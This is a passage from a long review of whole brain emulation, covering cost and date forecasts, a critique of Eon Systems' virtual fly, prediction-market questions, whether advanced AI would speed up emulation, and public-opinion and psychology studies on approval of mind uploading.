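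Schons also gives dates for emulation that he describes as optimistic. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the late 2090s. His human budget also depends on much cheaper scanning, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

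Schons expects researchers to build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, which would produce a generic model without any particular person's memories or personality. That is a much easier goal than the one the neuroscientists had in mind, because their definition required an emulation to be indistinguishable from the original.

### The Eon fly

Eon Systems' fly, which its chief executive called an upload in March 2026, shows that a working demonstration can be far from an emulation. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, wired according to the connectome, to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of the model's sensory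 neurons, and activity spreads through the network. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and passes instructions such as "turn left" to controllers that other programs had already trained to move like a fly.

The simulated fly has no working memory system in any ordinary sense. Eon's team acknowledges that learning and plasticity, the changes in connections by which brains store experience, are "largely missing". A real fly responds differently to sugar when it is hungry or has just had a bad experience, but this one does not. The company also says that activity in the model's visual system, which is prominent in the video, has little influence on what the fly does.

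Neuroscientists outside Eon doubted that the walking was evidence about the brain model. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Their "digital sphinx" walked realistically, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who builds connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, suggested that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

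For their experiment, Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon's engineers say they chose theirs partly by hand. But both systems contain a part that already generates walking, so walking is poor evidence that the brain model is right. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, points out that three simple rules could replace the connectome: groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. A better test would be to shuffle the connections at random and see whether the fly behaves worse.

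The brain model is better supported by evidence than the video. Before Eon used the model, Shiu and his colleagues had shown that it could predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming, and its predictions matched experiments on real flies. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, wants such tests to be standard. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that researchers should compare a model's internal activity with a living fly's and ask whether the model carries the memories of an individual animal.

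How closely an emulation must match the original brain is still an open question, which Sandberg's model represents with its first random draw. One reader of the critique argued that brains probably tolerate rough copying, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers. Another replied that errors of that kind are random and tend to cancel out, whereas a systematic error might not. For example, a minute quantity of LSD alters signalling in the same way across the whole brain and drastically changes the person's experience. If the second reader is right, a modeller who overlooked one important chemical could produce a person who seemed normal in most tests but went badly wrong in others.

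### Prediction platforms

Volunteers on the website Metaculus forecast events and revise their answers as news arrives, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. The question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) asks whether emulation will produce the first human-level digital intelligence. By October 2025, the community forecast from 434 forecasters was 1 per cent.

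This forecast is about which route will succeed first, and it is little evidence of whether emulation is possible. If neither emulation nor any other route succeeds before 2060, Metaculus will mark the question "Ambiguous". A forecaster who is certain that someone will emulate a human brain in 2070 could therefore still answer 1 per cent. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), showed a central estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Forecasters therefore agree far more about which route will succeed first than about when emulation will happen.

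Other questions on the site connect uploading to AGI. In July 2026, 92 Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5 per cent chance that mind uploading would come before AGI. The user will_aldred (2024) wrote a question on whether human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gives the community forecast for December 2024 as 1.5 per cent, with a range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. The forecast was 1 per cent in November 2025.

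People can update these forecasts, while the neuroscientists answered once. But the groups of forecasters are small, and nobody will learn for decades whether the answers about emulation were right. Forecasters get better by seeing their mistakes, so a good record on questions about next year is only weak support for a forecast about 2073.

### Whether advanced AI would bring emulation forward

The forecast of 1 per cent five years after AGI implies that very capable AI would not quickly lead to uploading. Some people who work on emulation expect the opposite. At a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he thought that the kind of network behind language models could learn the "structural language" of the brain,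 and that a project could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million. Another speaker, David Dalrymple, planned around AGI arriving in ten years and proposed using AI to fill in some of the values that scans leave out. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, passes on a forecast that uploading technology will exist by that month because of AI.

McIntyre's cost estimate looks far too low, since Schons now hopes to map a mouse brain for that amount, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The general idea has better support, because AI has already removed one of the worst delays in brain mapping. In 2022, processing images of a whole mouse brain on 1,000 GPUs would have taken 226 years. By 2025, better software and chips had cut that to one or two years, and PATHFINDER made a similar difference to proofreading.

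Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Suppose a project needs ten years of data analysis and twenty of laboratory work. An AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the total from thirty years to twenty, but it could not save more unless it also changed the laboratory work. Schons also expects the cost of equipment, the ethics of using human tissue and the skills that people learn only at the bench to slow progress.

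The main question is how much of the laboratory work a very capable AI could shorten or run in parallel. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, tries to estimate this, mostly for readers concerned about AI risk. He assumes a superintelligent AI, about $10 billion in equipment and thousands of microscopes working at once. He allows three to twelve months to learn how neurons change with experience, since cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and scanning a human two to four more. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. Some of the supporting calculations are rough because they come from appendices that he says are mostly the work of the AI model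 Claude.

The analysis is sceptical about emulation but suggests that the speed-up would be enormous. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest, and djbinder thinks it could follow AGI by a few years. The combined forecasts in AI Impacts' last two surveys reach even odds in the 2040s that machines will outperform people at every task. If AGI arrived then, djbinder's estimate implies that emulation could come long before the neuroscientists' date of 2125. The Metaculus forecasters' 1 per cent may be consistent with this, because their question concerns AGI, which may be much less capable than a superintelligence, and because emulation that is possible within five years will not happen unless somebody pays for it.

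AI might also remove the commercial reason to pay for emulation. By djbinder's estimate, one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end GPUs and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Even if it ran at five times human speed, it would cost tens of times as much as a skilled employee. Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* shows a lower forecast of about $5,300 per hour of the emulation's own time, though only 41 people contributed and their range went up to $236,000. At either price, a company that wanted intellectual work done would choose an ordinary AI system. Medical researchers and people who hope to survive their own deaths would still have reasons to want an emulation, but they have much less money than the AI industry.

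djbinder mainly asks whether spending on emulation now would make the arrival of advanced AI safer, for instance by providing trusted human minds running on computers. He thinks it would help only if governments halted AI development for long enough to finish an emulation. He gives a one in ten chance that emulations would be useful for this at all, and the same chance that such a halt would be possible. He estimates that a $100 million investment would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, which would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed. If emulations that arrived in time cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the investment would reduce it by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1, or three in a million.

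As with Sandberg's model, the result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Changing both of the one in ten chances to one in two would make the benefit 25 times as large.

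## Opinion polls of the public

Pollsters have asked members of the public whether they approve of uploading and whether they would choose it for themselves. They have seldom asked whether emulation is possible and by what year, as surveys of neuroscientists and forecasters have. The most useful poll is an American one from 2023, but only two of its questions were about uploading. Other researchers have questioned much smaller groups in more depth, or asked larger ones about brain implants, which are closer to existing technology.

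### The 2023 survey of US adults

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard digital minds, runs the AIMS survey. Between May and July 2023 it ran a one-off supplement, mostly about the risks of AI, in which respondents also predicted early dates for the arrival of advanced AI. The 1,099 adult respondents came from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and the institute weighted their answers to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

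For the first uploading question, respondents placed themselves on a scale between a case for uploading and a case against it. The case for it was that uploaded humans could use fewer resources, live longer without biological disease, and be more intelligent and better able to improve the world. The case against it was that uploading would mean "we are no longer truly human", would change how we want to live, and would distract us from improving the real world. For the second question, respondents saw no arguments and said whether they agreed with a plain statement of support for humans uploading their minds into computers in the future.

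*AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the institute's summary for policymakers, reports that 59 per cent of Americans opposed mind uploading, but does not specify which of the two questions produced the figure. If it was the first, those respondents had just read short cases for and against uploading. If it was the second, presumably 41 per cent agreed with the statement of support and the rest disagreed.

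The 59 per cent may also exclude people with no opinion, because the institute counts only respondents who had an opinion on agree-or-disagree questions. If a fifth of the sample had none, the figure would be 47 per cent of all adults. It falls below half once more than about 15 per cent have no opinion, which is quite possible for a subject as unfamiliar as uploading. In the same survey, 19 per cent were uncertain whether AI development was moving too fast, even though AI had been in the news for months.

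Excluding people with no opinion does not change the ratio of opponents to supporters. If 59 per cent of those with an opinion were opposed, opponents outnumbered supporters by roughly three to two. A headline that "most Americans oppose mind uploading" might still be wrong, because opponents could be less than half of the public once people with no opinion are counted.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. In the supplement, 71 per cent supported government regulation to slow down AI, while 37 per cent agreed with a statement opposing it. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so some respondents probably agreed with both. The same tendency would have raised support for uploading on the second question, so opposition may have been a little stronger than the answers suggest.

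However, the respondents had already answered many questions about AI causing human extinction, seeking power and harming future generations. The uploading questions probably came near the end, with the ones about science fiction. The earlier questions may have made people warier of uploading. The institute could have measured this effect by asking half of the sample about uploading first.

### Bans on enhanced humans and hybrids

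Support for banning related technologies was higher than opposition to uploading. Of respondents with an opinion, 71 per cent supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72 per cent supported one on "robot-human hybrids". In the first AIMS survey, in 2021, Pauketat and her colleagues found about 63 and 65 per cent support for the same bans.

The rise may not be entirely due to a change of opinion. The 2021 questions appeared in a survey about how people should treat sentient machines, and the 2023 questions in a survey about whether machines would harm people. ChatGPT was released between the two, so some people had probably become more worried about AI, but the surveys cannot show how much of the rise was due to worry and how much to the surrounding questions.

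The survey did not define "AI-enhanced human" or "robot-human hybrid" for respondents, so someone with an AI-powered hearing aid or prosthetic limb could count as either. The institute presumes that most people pictured something more futuristic, like the cyborg policeman in *RoboCop*, and suggests that an uploaded mind might also belong in one of these categories. But respondents who pictured RoboCop were not giving their opinion of uploaded minds.

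More people would ban enhanced humans than oppose uploading, which is odd because uploading replaces the whole body and brain. Part of the explanation may be that people tend to agree with survey statements, which raises support for a ban when the statement is "I support a global ban" and for uploading when it is "I support" uploading. People may also find a hybrid in the street more threatening than a mind that stays inside a computer. Those who answered the first uploading question had also read some arguments for uploading, whereas the questions about bans came with no arguments.

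Seventy per cent of respondents supported a third proposal, a global ban on developing sentience, the capacity for positive and negative experiences, in "robots/AIs". The institute's definition of robots and AIs, which respondents were given, included "virtual copies of human brains" as an example. Read literally, the ban would therefore outlaw any upload that could feel but allow one that felt nothing, the outcome that people hoping to survive by uploading most want to avoid. Very few respondents can have meant this, and most were probably thinking of chatbots, so the literal wording is a poor guide to their views on uploading.

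### Two panels, two publics

The institute has not published results on uploading from later surveys. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions a 2025 wave of AIMS and another supplement but describes no questions about uploading. For the 2024 wave, the institute asked two groups of Americans the same questions in the same two months. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two groups, 1,099 people from the Ipsos panels and 1,510 from the opt-in panel Prolific. The researchers paid for Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

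The two groups gave significantly different answers to 82 per cent of the questions. They also differed in ways that Prolific's quotas do not control:

| | Ipsos panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
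| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The 82 per cent is less serious than it sounds, because many of the differences could be small. With samples this large, a gap of about four points is enough to be statistically significant. The nine-point gap on the ban is more informative, because that question is much like the ones about uploading.

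To test whether weighting could correct the Prolific sample, Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of each gap between it and the Ipsos sample came from differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These traits explained about 8 per cent of the gap in caution towards AI and 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern for it. On the other four measures, the Prolific group scored lower than the Ipsos group, although these traits should have made it score higher. The two groups must therefore differ in some way that the team did not measure.

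Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as more representative of the nation, and it does match the census more closely on most traits. But its members also signed up for survey panels, so both samples consist of volunteers. Neither sample matched the census on income, where 39 per cent of people fall into the top band.

The Ipsos group scored higher on all six measures, including both moral concern for AI and caution towards it. This is puzzling, because in the 2023 supplement people who were more cautious about AI tended to show *less* moral concern for it. Some Ipsos respondents may simply have agreed with whatever they read. The 2023 supplement's attention check instructed respondents to choose "Agree", so anyone who always chose "Agree" would have passed it. If such people were more common in the Ipsos panels, the true level of support for the ban might lie between 57 and 66 per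 cent.

A percentage from Prolific could thus easily be ten points away from the national figure on whether to ban or allow a new kind of mind, and the error would probably be towards permissiveness. Randomised experiments on Prolific largely avoid this problem, but Pauketat and colleagues caution that a message that persuades Prolific users may be less persuasive to the general public, which is more religious.

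### The Nottingham studies

Angela Thornton, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, has asked the public about uploading in much more detail. Her first survey, *Mind uploading - freedom or slavery?* (2020), was an online questionnaire for 82 people, mainly in the United Kingdom. Just over a quarter said they would upload their minds if their body was dying, almost twice as many said they would not, and the rest were unsure. Excluding the unsure, as the Sentience Institute does, would raise the share willing to upload to about a third.

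For a second study in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) built a website called Afterlives, which tells the stories of two fictional men whose minds are uploaded. Nathan, from the Amazon comedy *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a luxurious virtual world after a car accident. Simon, from the horror game *Soma*, wakes in 2104 as a copy of a brain scan made in 2015 and finds that a meteor has destroyed almost everything on Earth's surface. The site combined edited clips with narration and paused for questions. The team recruited 128 people, most of them through Prolific, between February 2023 and February 2024. Visits averaged 71 minutes.

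Before seeing the stories, 31 per cent of participants claimed to be "very" or "extremely" aware of mind uploading. This is hard to reconcile with Thornton's article in The Conversation, *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible*, which describes the public as having hardly any awareness of the academic debate. People may know the idea from films without knowing that anyone takes it seriously. Some also claim to know things that they do not. To catch this, the Sentience Institute asked people in its 2023 supplement whether they had heard of three decoys, such as a "singular classifier". Similar decoys would have shown how far to trust the 31 per cent.

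At the end, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body was dying. As in 2020, a sizeable proportion were unsure.

Their other answers suggest that many had mixed feelings. Most were troubled by no longer being strictly human, and most were concerned that the upload would not truly be them. Only a minority saw an upload's existence as a direct continuation of the earlier life. Most nevertheless thought it would be a life worth living, usually as a "new chapter". The team took the wording of these questions from *Soma*, in which a character asks Simon the same questions, and noted that they did not follow normal rules of survey design.

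Just over half of participants preferred a physical form, and a substantial proportion said it depended on the form. Living as an avatar was the least popular choice, and a robot body also had little appeal. When offered immortality or a fixed term of extra life whose length they could choose, 41 per cent took the fixed term, over a third took immortality, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Of those who wanted neither, one wrote that "there is a charm in becoming compost", and several had religious reasons.

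Most of Thornton's participants would want to survive only as an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. This is close to the 27.5 per cent of philosophers who thought that uploading was survival, but the philosophers were judging whether the person lives on, while the participants were choosing what they would accept. The participants had also just watched Simon insist that the copies are "not us".

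The team then asked participants to rank their top three from a list of thirteen possible benefits, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Being there for loved ones after death came first with 165 points. Greater happiness and well-being scored 98, and freedom from physical pain scored 81. Enhanced cognitive abilities scored 32, and a smaller impact on the planet came twelfth with 13. On a similar list of worries, mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, ahead of life losing its meaning (71). Hacking and the fear of being "just a copy or clone" scored 66 each.

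These rankings suggest that the American question may have been unbalanced. Its case in favour began with using fewer resources, which almost nobody at Nottingham cared about, and didn't mention loved ones. Its case against began with no longer being truly human, which troubled most of the Nottingham participants. A pollster who replaced the first argument with "you could stay with your family" might well record less than 59 per cent opposition. But the Nottingham group had spent an hour with two men who died young, which may have made them think more about loved ones.

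### Whether approval has risen

Thornton and colleagues conclude that awareness of uploading has hardly changed in recent years while favourability has "significantly increased". Thornton (2024), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Our futures in mind uploading*, reaches the same conclusion. The main evidence is that the share of people who would upload rose from just over a quarter in 2020 to 38 per cent in the later study.

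These percentages come from small groups, about 22 of 82 people and 49 of 128. The paper reports no significance test. If both groups were random samples of the same population, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 24, so it would not quite be statistically significant by the usual test.

Sampling error matters less than the other differences between the two studies. Participants in 2020 filled in a questionnaire, while those in 2023 and 2024 spent more than an hour with two sympathetic characters before answering the question about their own deaths. The second group came mostly from Prolific and was more ethnically mixed than the population of Britain, where most of the first group lived. In the second group, 27 per cent described themselves as white, 20 per cent as black, 19 per cent as mixed, 16 per cent as Asian and 18 per cent as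 something else. The AIMS comparison found a gap of nine points on a single question between two groups of Americans who answered at the same time. A difference of 11 or 12 points between two much smaller groups, years apart, could arise without anyone changing their mind.

Participants were asked for their view of mind uploading at the start of the website, before they met Nathan or Simon in the stories, and slightly more were favourable than unfavourable. The 2020 group was less favourable overall. The stories therefore cannot explain the whole difference, although the change of participants still could.

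The team asked for the favourability rating again at the end. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether opinions changed during the visit. The published paper gives the first rating but not the second, though anyone could calculate it from the data in a public repository. Without a control group, the comparison would not show which part of the experience caused any change. The team say they lacked the money for one, and acknowledge that the clips may have primed people to answer in certain ways.

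To find out whether approval is rising, a pollster would need to ask the same question several years apart, recruiting the samples in the same way each time. The Sentience Institute is well placed to do this because it already has a 2023 figure and regularly repeats its main survey.

### From treatment to enhancement

The closest larger body of evidence is on attitudes to brain implants. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a nationally representative sample about computer chips that would improve the concentration and information processing of healthy people. According to a summary by Thornton and colleagues, roughly two thirds were worried about such implants, and a similar share would not want one. Pew also ran six focus groups, whose members were particularly uneasy about technology that would turn healthy people into "superhumans".

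In two experiments published in 2022, Sattler and Pietralla found that participants were more willing to accept brain stimulators and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a machine, when the devices treated illness by restoring normal function than when they took people beyond it. The sample may have leaned towards keen internet users, who tend to like technology, so the general public could be more cautious about both uses.

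Enthusiasm for gadgets does not seem to be enough to overcome the unease. In a study published in 2005, Arras and Cerqui surveyed more than 2,000 visitors to a robotics exhibit about having a mobile phone implanted in the brain. The visitors were disproportionately young, male, well educated and interested in robots, but their reaction was still largely negative. Those under 18 were more open to it, which might mean that acceptance will grow as younger generations replace older ones, or only that teenagers are more adventurous than adults. Surveying the same generation again in its thirties would help to distinguish these explanations.

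Uploading could be seen as either treatment or enhancement. Thornton and colleagues discuss it as enhancement, because an upload could do things that no human brain can. For someone who is dying, though, it would be closer to a last treatment. In the first AIMS question, uploading offered both freedom from disease and enhanced intelligence, so it is unclear which one respondents were reacting to. The Nottingham question about a dying body described only the medical situation, and participants' rankings are consistent with seeing uploading as treatment, since they valued an end to pain far above greater cognitive ability.

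An experiment could test this by describing uploading to half of a sample as a way to save dying patients and to the other half as a way to make healthy people more intelligent. If opinion on uploading resembles opinion on implants, the first description should get noticeably more support. How much more cannot be predicted from the implant surveys, because an implant leaves the patient's brain in place, whereas the most likely uploading methods destroy it. People who fear being only a copy might object just as strongly to either description.

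Other public worries about implants apply more directly to uploading. Thornton and colleagues cite findings by Pew and by Sattler and Pietralla that people fear hackers could control or manipulate a brain implant. They also cite surveys in which the vast majority of both the public and people in the neural-device industry wanted ethical guidelines, but the public gave higher priority to privacy and consent. An upload would have more to lose from a hacker than a patient with an implant, because the whole person would be stored on somebody else's computer. This may be why "ownership of my mind", with 64 points, ranked just behind hacking among the Nottingham participants' fears.

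Many people also expect the benefits to go to the rich. A 2013 Pew report found that Americans thought only the wealthy would have access to treatments that greatly extended life. Thornton's participants shared the concern but did not rank it highly. Unequal access scored 49 points, about half as many as torture.

### Dates the public has not given

Neither the Sentience Institute nor Thornton's team asked when uploading will happen, and no representative poll seems to have done so. AIMS respondents have guessed how many years it will take to create artificial general intelligence, human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI. Because the survey's definition of AI includes copies of human brains, some may have had uploads in mind when they gave a date for sentient AI, but their answers can't be separated from everyone else's.

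The first uploading question also did not address whether uploading will ever be possible. It told respondents that humans could upload their minds in the future, then asked what they thought of the idea. Respondents who considered uploading impossible had to set that belief aside, choose a point on the scale anyway, or perhaps treat the question as a reason to object.

A pollster who did ask for a date would have to decide how to count people who answer "never". The Sentience Institute leaves them out when it calculates median dates for advanced AI, but doing this for uploading could be very misleading. Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 think uploading will never happen, and the median date among the other 60 is 2060. Only 30 of the 100 then expect it by 2060. The median for the whole group would be the date by which 50 expect it, which could be a century later. The neuroscientists'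 median of 2125 for human emulation includes those who chose "Never", so a median for the public would need to include such answers to be comparable.

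## Psychological studies of who approves and who objects

Polls show how many people oppose uploading, but usually not what kind of people they are or why they object. A University of Helsinki group led by Michael Laakasuo has tried to find out by asking people to read a short story about a scientist who uploads himself and judge what he did. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four such studies, with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. Two later papers from the group both use another sample of 1,007 people.

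### The story of Henry Willington

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) print their version of the story in full in *The dark path to eternal life*. In 2050 Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist, injects himself with a swarm of cell-sized machines. A machine observes one of his brain cells and sends the data to a computer, which builds a simulated copy of the cell. The machine then takes the cell's place and acts on instructions from the simulation. When the machines have replaced every cell, the computer disconnects them. Henry's body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

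The roboticist Hans Moravec described this procedure in 1988. It replaces the brain gradually, which many people find easier to accept than slicing and scanning it. The story also tells readers that Henry wakes up, which settles the question that divided the philosophers. The researchers chose a method that leaves no living original so that participants would not have to think about two Henrys.

After reading the story, participants answer nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how moral Henry's decision was, whether it makes them angry and whether he should be punished. Their average is the approval score. (The first study used ten similar questions and scored disapproval.)

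In the 2021 version, Henry experiments on himself because permits for human experiments would take too long. This complicates the results, because someone who has no objection to uploading but thinks scientists should not dodge ethical review would rate him lower. Two of the nine items, on punishment and on whether the law should allow what he did, apply at least as well to an illicit experiment as to uploading.

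### What the group varied at random

Two of the 2018 studies were true experiments, both in a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki. In the first, 160 visitors each read one of four versions of the story, in which Henry moved his mind into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the versions.

In the second study, 221 visitors read a version in which Henry swallows the machines in a capsule, because the group suspected the needle might disgust people. Henry's heart stopped along with his brain in half of the copies and kept beating in the rest. Half of the visitors also read how he felt after the transfer. Neither change made a detectable difference.

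The experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues do not quite support their conclusion that people condemn the transfer of a mind, wherever it goes. About forty people read each version in the first study, so a small difference between versions could easily have gone unnoticed. More importantly, nobody read a story without an upload. If a control group had read about Henry illegally testing a memory implant on himself and disapproved just as much, the transfer would not be what bothered people.

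### Purity, disgust and other traits

The other findings are all correlations between approval and participants' existing traits. The group measured these traits with questionnaires and used multiple regression, which estimates how approval varies with one trait among people who are alike on the other traits in the analysis.

The two most important questionnaires cover purity and sexual disgust. The first asks whether people agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and the second asks how disgusting they find things like hearing two strangers having sex. The table gives the change in approval, in points on the seven-point scale, for each extra point on a questionnaire. The American figures have their signs reversed because that study scored disapproval.

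| | US, online (268) | Espoo library (160) | Espoo library (221) | Finnish students, online (303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing purity | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Enthusiasm for science fiction | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Sexual disgust | Not reported | Not measured | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Religiosity | −0.11 | No link after allowing for moral values | Not reported | Not measured |

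These effects are modest. Two library visitors who were two points apart on purity but otherwise alike would differ by about half a point in approval. The traits in each final calculation together accounted for nearly a third of the variation in approval at the library, about a fifth in the American sample and 9 per cent among the students.

Only purity and science fiction were linked to attitudes toward mind uploading in both the United States and Finland. Religious Americans disapproved more even after the researchers controlled for purity, but religion did not help predict Finns' attitudes once the analysis included moral values. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that being religious means something different in a very secular country.

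Older people disapproved more in both countries. At the library, someone of 65 scored about 0.8 points lower than someone of 25, but this gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar moral values and sensitivity to disgust. Women at the library scored about half a point lower than men, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for enthusiasm for science fiction. The American men and women did not differ.

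Many plausible traits had no link with approval, including skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, worry about infection, disgust at germs, disgust at dishonesty, education, and all six dimensions of a standard personality test. The group also tested whether people who enjoy careful reasoning approve more, since many advocates of uploading gather on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. They did, but the link disappeared once the group accounted for purity.

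The 2018 paper was exploratory, and the group added and dropped variables as it went, which makes chance findings likely. The group estimated that a calculation with twelve predictors has about a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. It therefore dismissed three other moral values whose links with approval did not recur consistently. One of them, concern about harm, did predict disapproval in both library studies, so it may have been real for those visitors. The findings on purity and science fiction are better supported because they appeared in all four studies.

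### Why sexual disgust might matter

Nobody has established why people who are easily disgusted by sex tend to object to uploading. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo reasoned that digital copies could multiply by division, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. The 2018 paper proposes that both reactions come from a dislike of treating people as objects, since several items on the disgust scale describe being the target of someone else's desire.

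The story itself disgusted few people. Average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" Henry's actions were fell between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7. Being easily disgusted may therefore reflect a broader outlook rather than a reaction to the story. Social conservatism is the obvious candidate, because the scale also asks about pornography and casual sex.

The 2021 study tested this on a further sample of 1,007 native English speakers from Prolific, an opt-in panel. Sexual disgust again correlated negatively with approval (−0.32), the strongest correlation for any trait measured. Conservatives also disapproved more, but the link with disgust remained after controlling for politics. However, the study measured politics with a single nine-point question, which probably missed much of what makes someone traditional about sex and the body.

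### Fear of death, suicide and the afterlife

As might be expected, people who feared death more were slightly more approving of uploading in the second library study, by 0.14 points for each point of death anxiety. The link fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for sexual disgust.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved of Henry more, and infer that people see uploading as extending life rather than killing oneself. But the paper says that higher scores on its suicide questionnaire mean greater *acceptance*, with items such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". If that description is right, people who accept suicide approved of Henry more, the reverse of the reported result.

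The link with suicide attitudes also fell from 0.15 to 0.07 when the group controlled for purity and the other moral values, which supports this reading. People who value purity tend to condemn suicide, and they also disapproved of Henry. Controlling for purity should therefore weaken the link if people who accept suicide are more likely to accept uploading, but strengthen it if people who condemn suicide are. The data are public, so anyone could check this.

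Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, examined beliefs about the afterlife. Their analyses were exploratory and used the same 1,007 people as the 2021 study, so they are not an independent check on earlier results. Average approval was 4.58 among people who thought consciousness ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. Participants answered the afterlife question after reading about Henry, which could have influenced a few of them.

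People who felt that their lives matter in the grand scheme of things also approved less (a correlation of −0.19). The paper suggests that they expect to leave a legacy and so have less need of a technological afterlife. The link was strongest among people unsure about an afterlife, but the margins of error for the three groups overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Having no need for uploading does not explain why believers would think it *wrong*. The 2023 paper notes that most people do not need glasses and do not condemn those who wear them. It proposes that religious people may see uploading as suicide, or as making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper's claim that people do not see uploading as suicide.

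There is some experimental evidence that technology can reduce atheists' fear of death, as the idea of heaven does for believers. The 2023 paper cites 2020 research by Vail and colleagues in which the prospect of indefinite life extension reduced atheists' fear of death, but the prospect of a surviving soul did not. That research concerned medicine, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

### Science fiction and cause

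The 2018 paper describes exposure to uploading through books and films from a young age as an important factor in approval. Its evidence is that self-described keen consumers of science fiction approve more. But people who already like the idea of leaving their bodies may seek out novels about it, or some other trait, such as curiosity about how things work, might lead people to both science fiction and approval.

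*Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, a study of methods for improving healthy people's thinking, gives some reason to suspect that curiosity explains why science fiction fans are more accepting. Enthusiasm for science fiction weakly predicted acceptance, but it correlated at 0.56 with investigative interests, meaning a liking for research and problem-solving. For one of the two classes of method in the study, science fiction enthusiasm predicted nothing beyond what those interests already did, although for the other class the interests added nothing. Few participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their views, and most who did used it as an argument against enhancement.

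To find out whether fiction changes people's views of mind uploading, researchers would have to assign it at random. Half of a sample could watch a few episodes of *Upload* and the other half an unrelated comedy, and a month later everyone could judge Henry. Thornton's Nottingham study came closest to this design, but all of its participants saw the same material. Gloomy and cheerful stories might also have opposite effects, and the Helsinki questionnaire does not distinguish fans of utopias from fans of horror.

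### Machiavellianism

Some writers on AI safety worry that the first people to upload themselves could be callous and want power. Before collecting data for the 2021 study, Laakasuo's group registered a prediction that people with psychopathic traits, such as impulsiveness and a lack of concern for others, would approve of Henry more.

The link between psychopathy and approval of mind uploading was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant after a minor change to the model. The researchers then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative approach to other people, and found a more robust link. Machiavellianism still predicted approval when the model also included psychopathy and narcissism, neither of which predicted it. Because the researchers chose Machiavellianism after seeing the data, the finding needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

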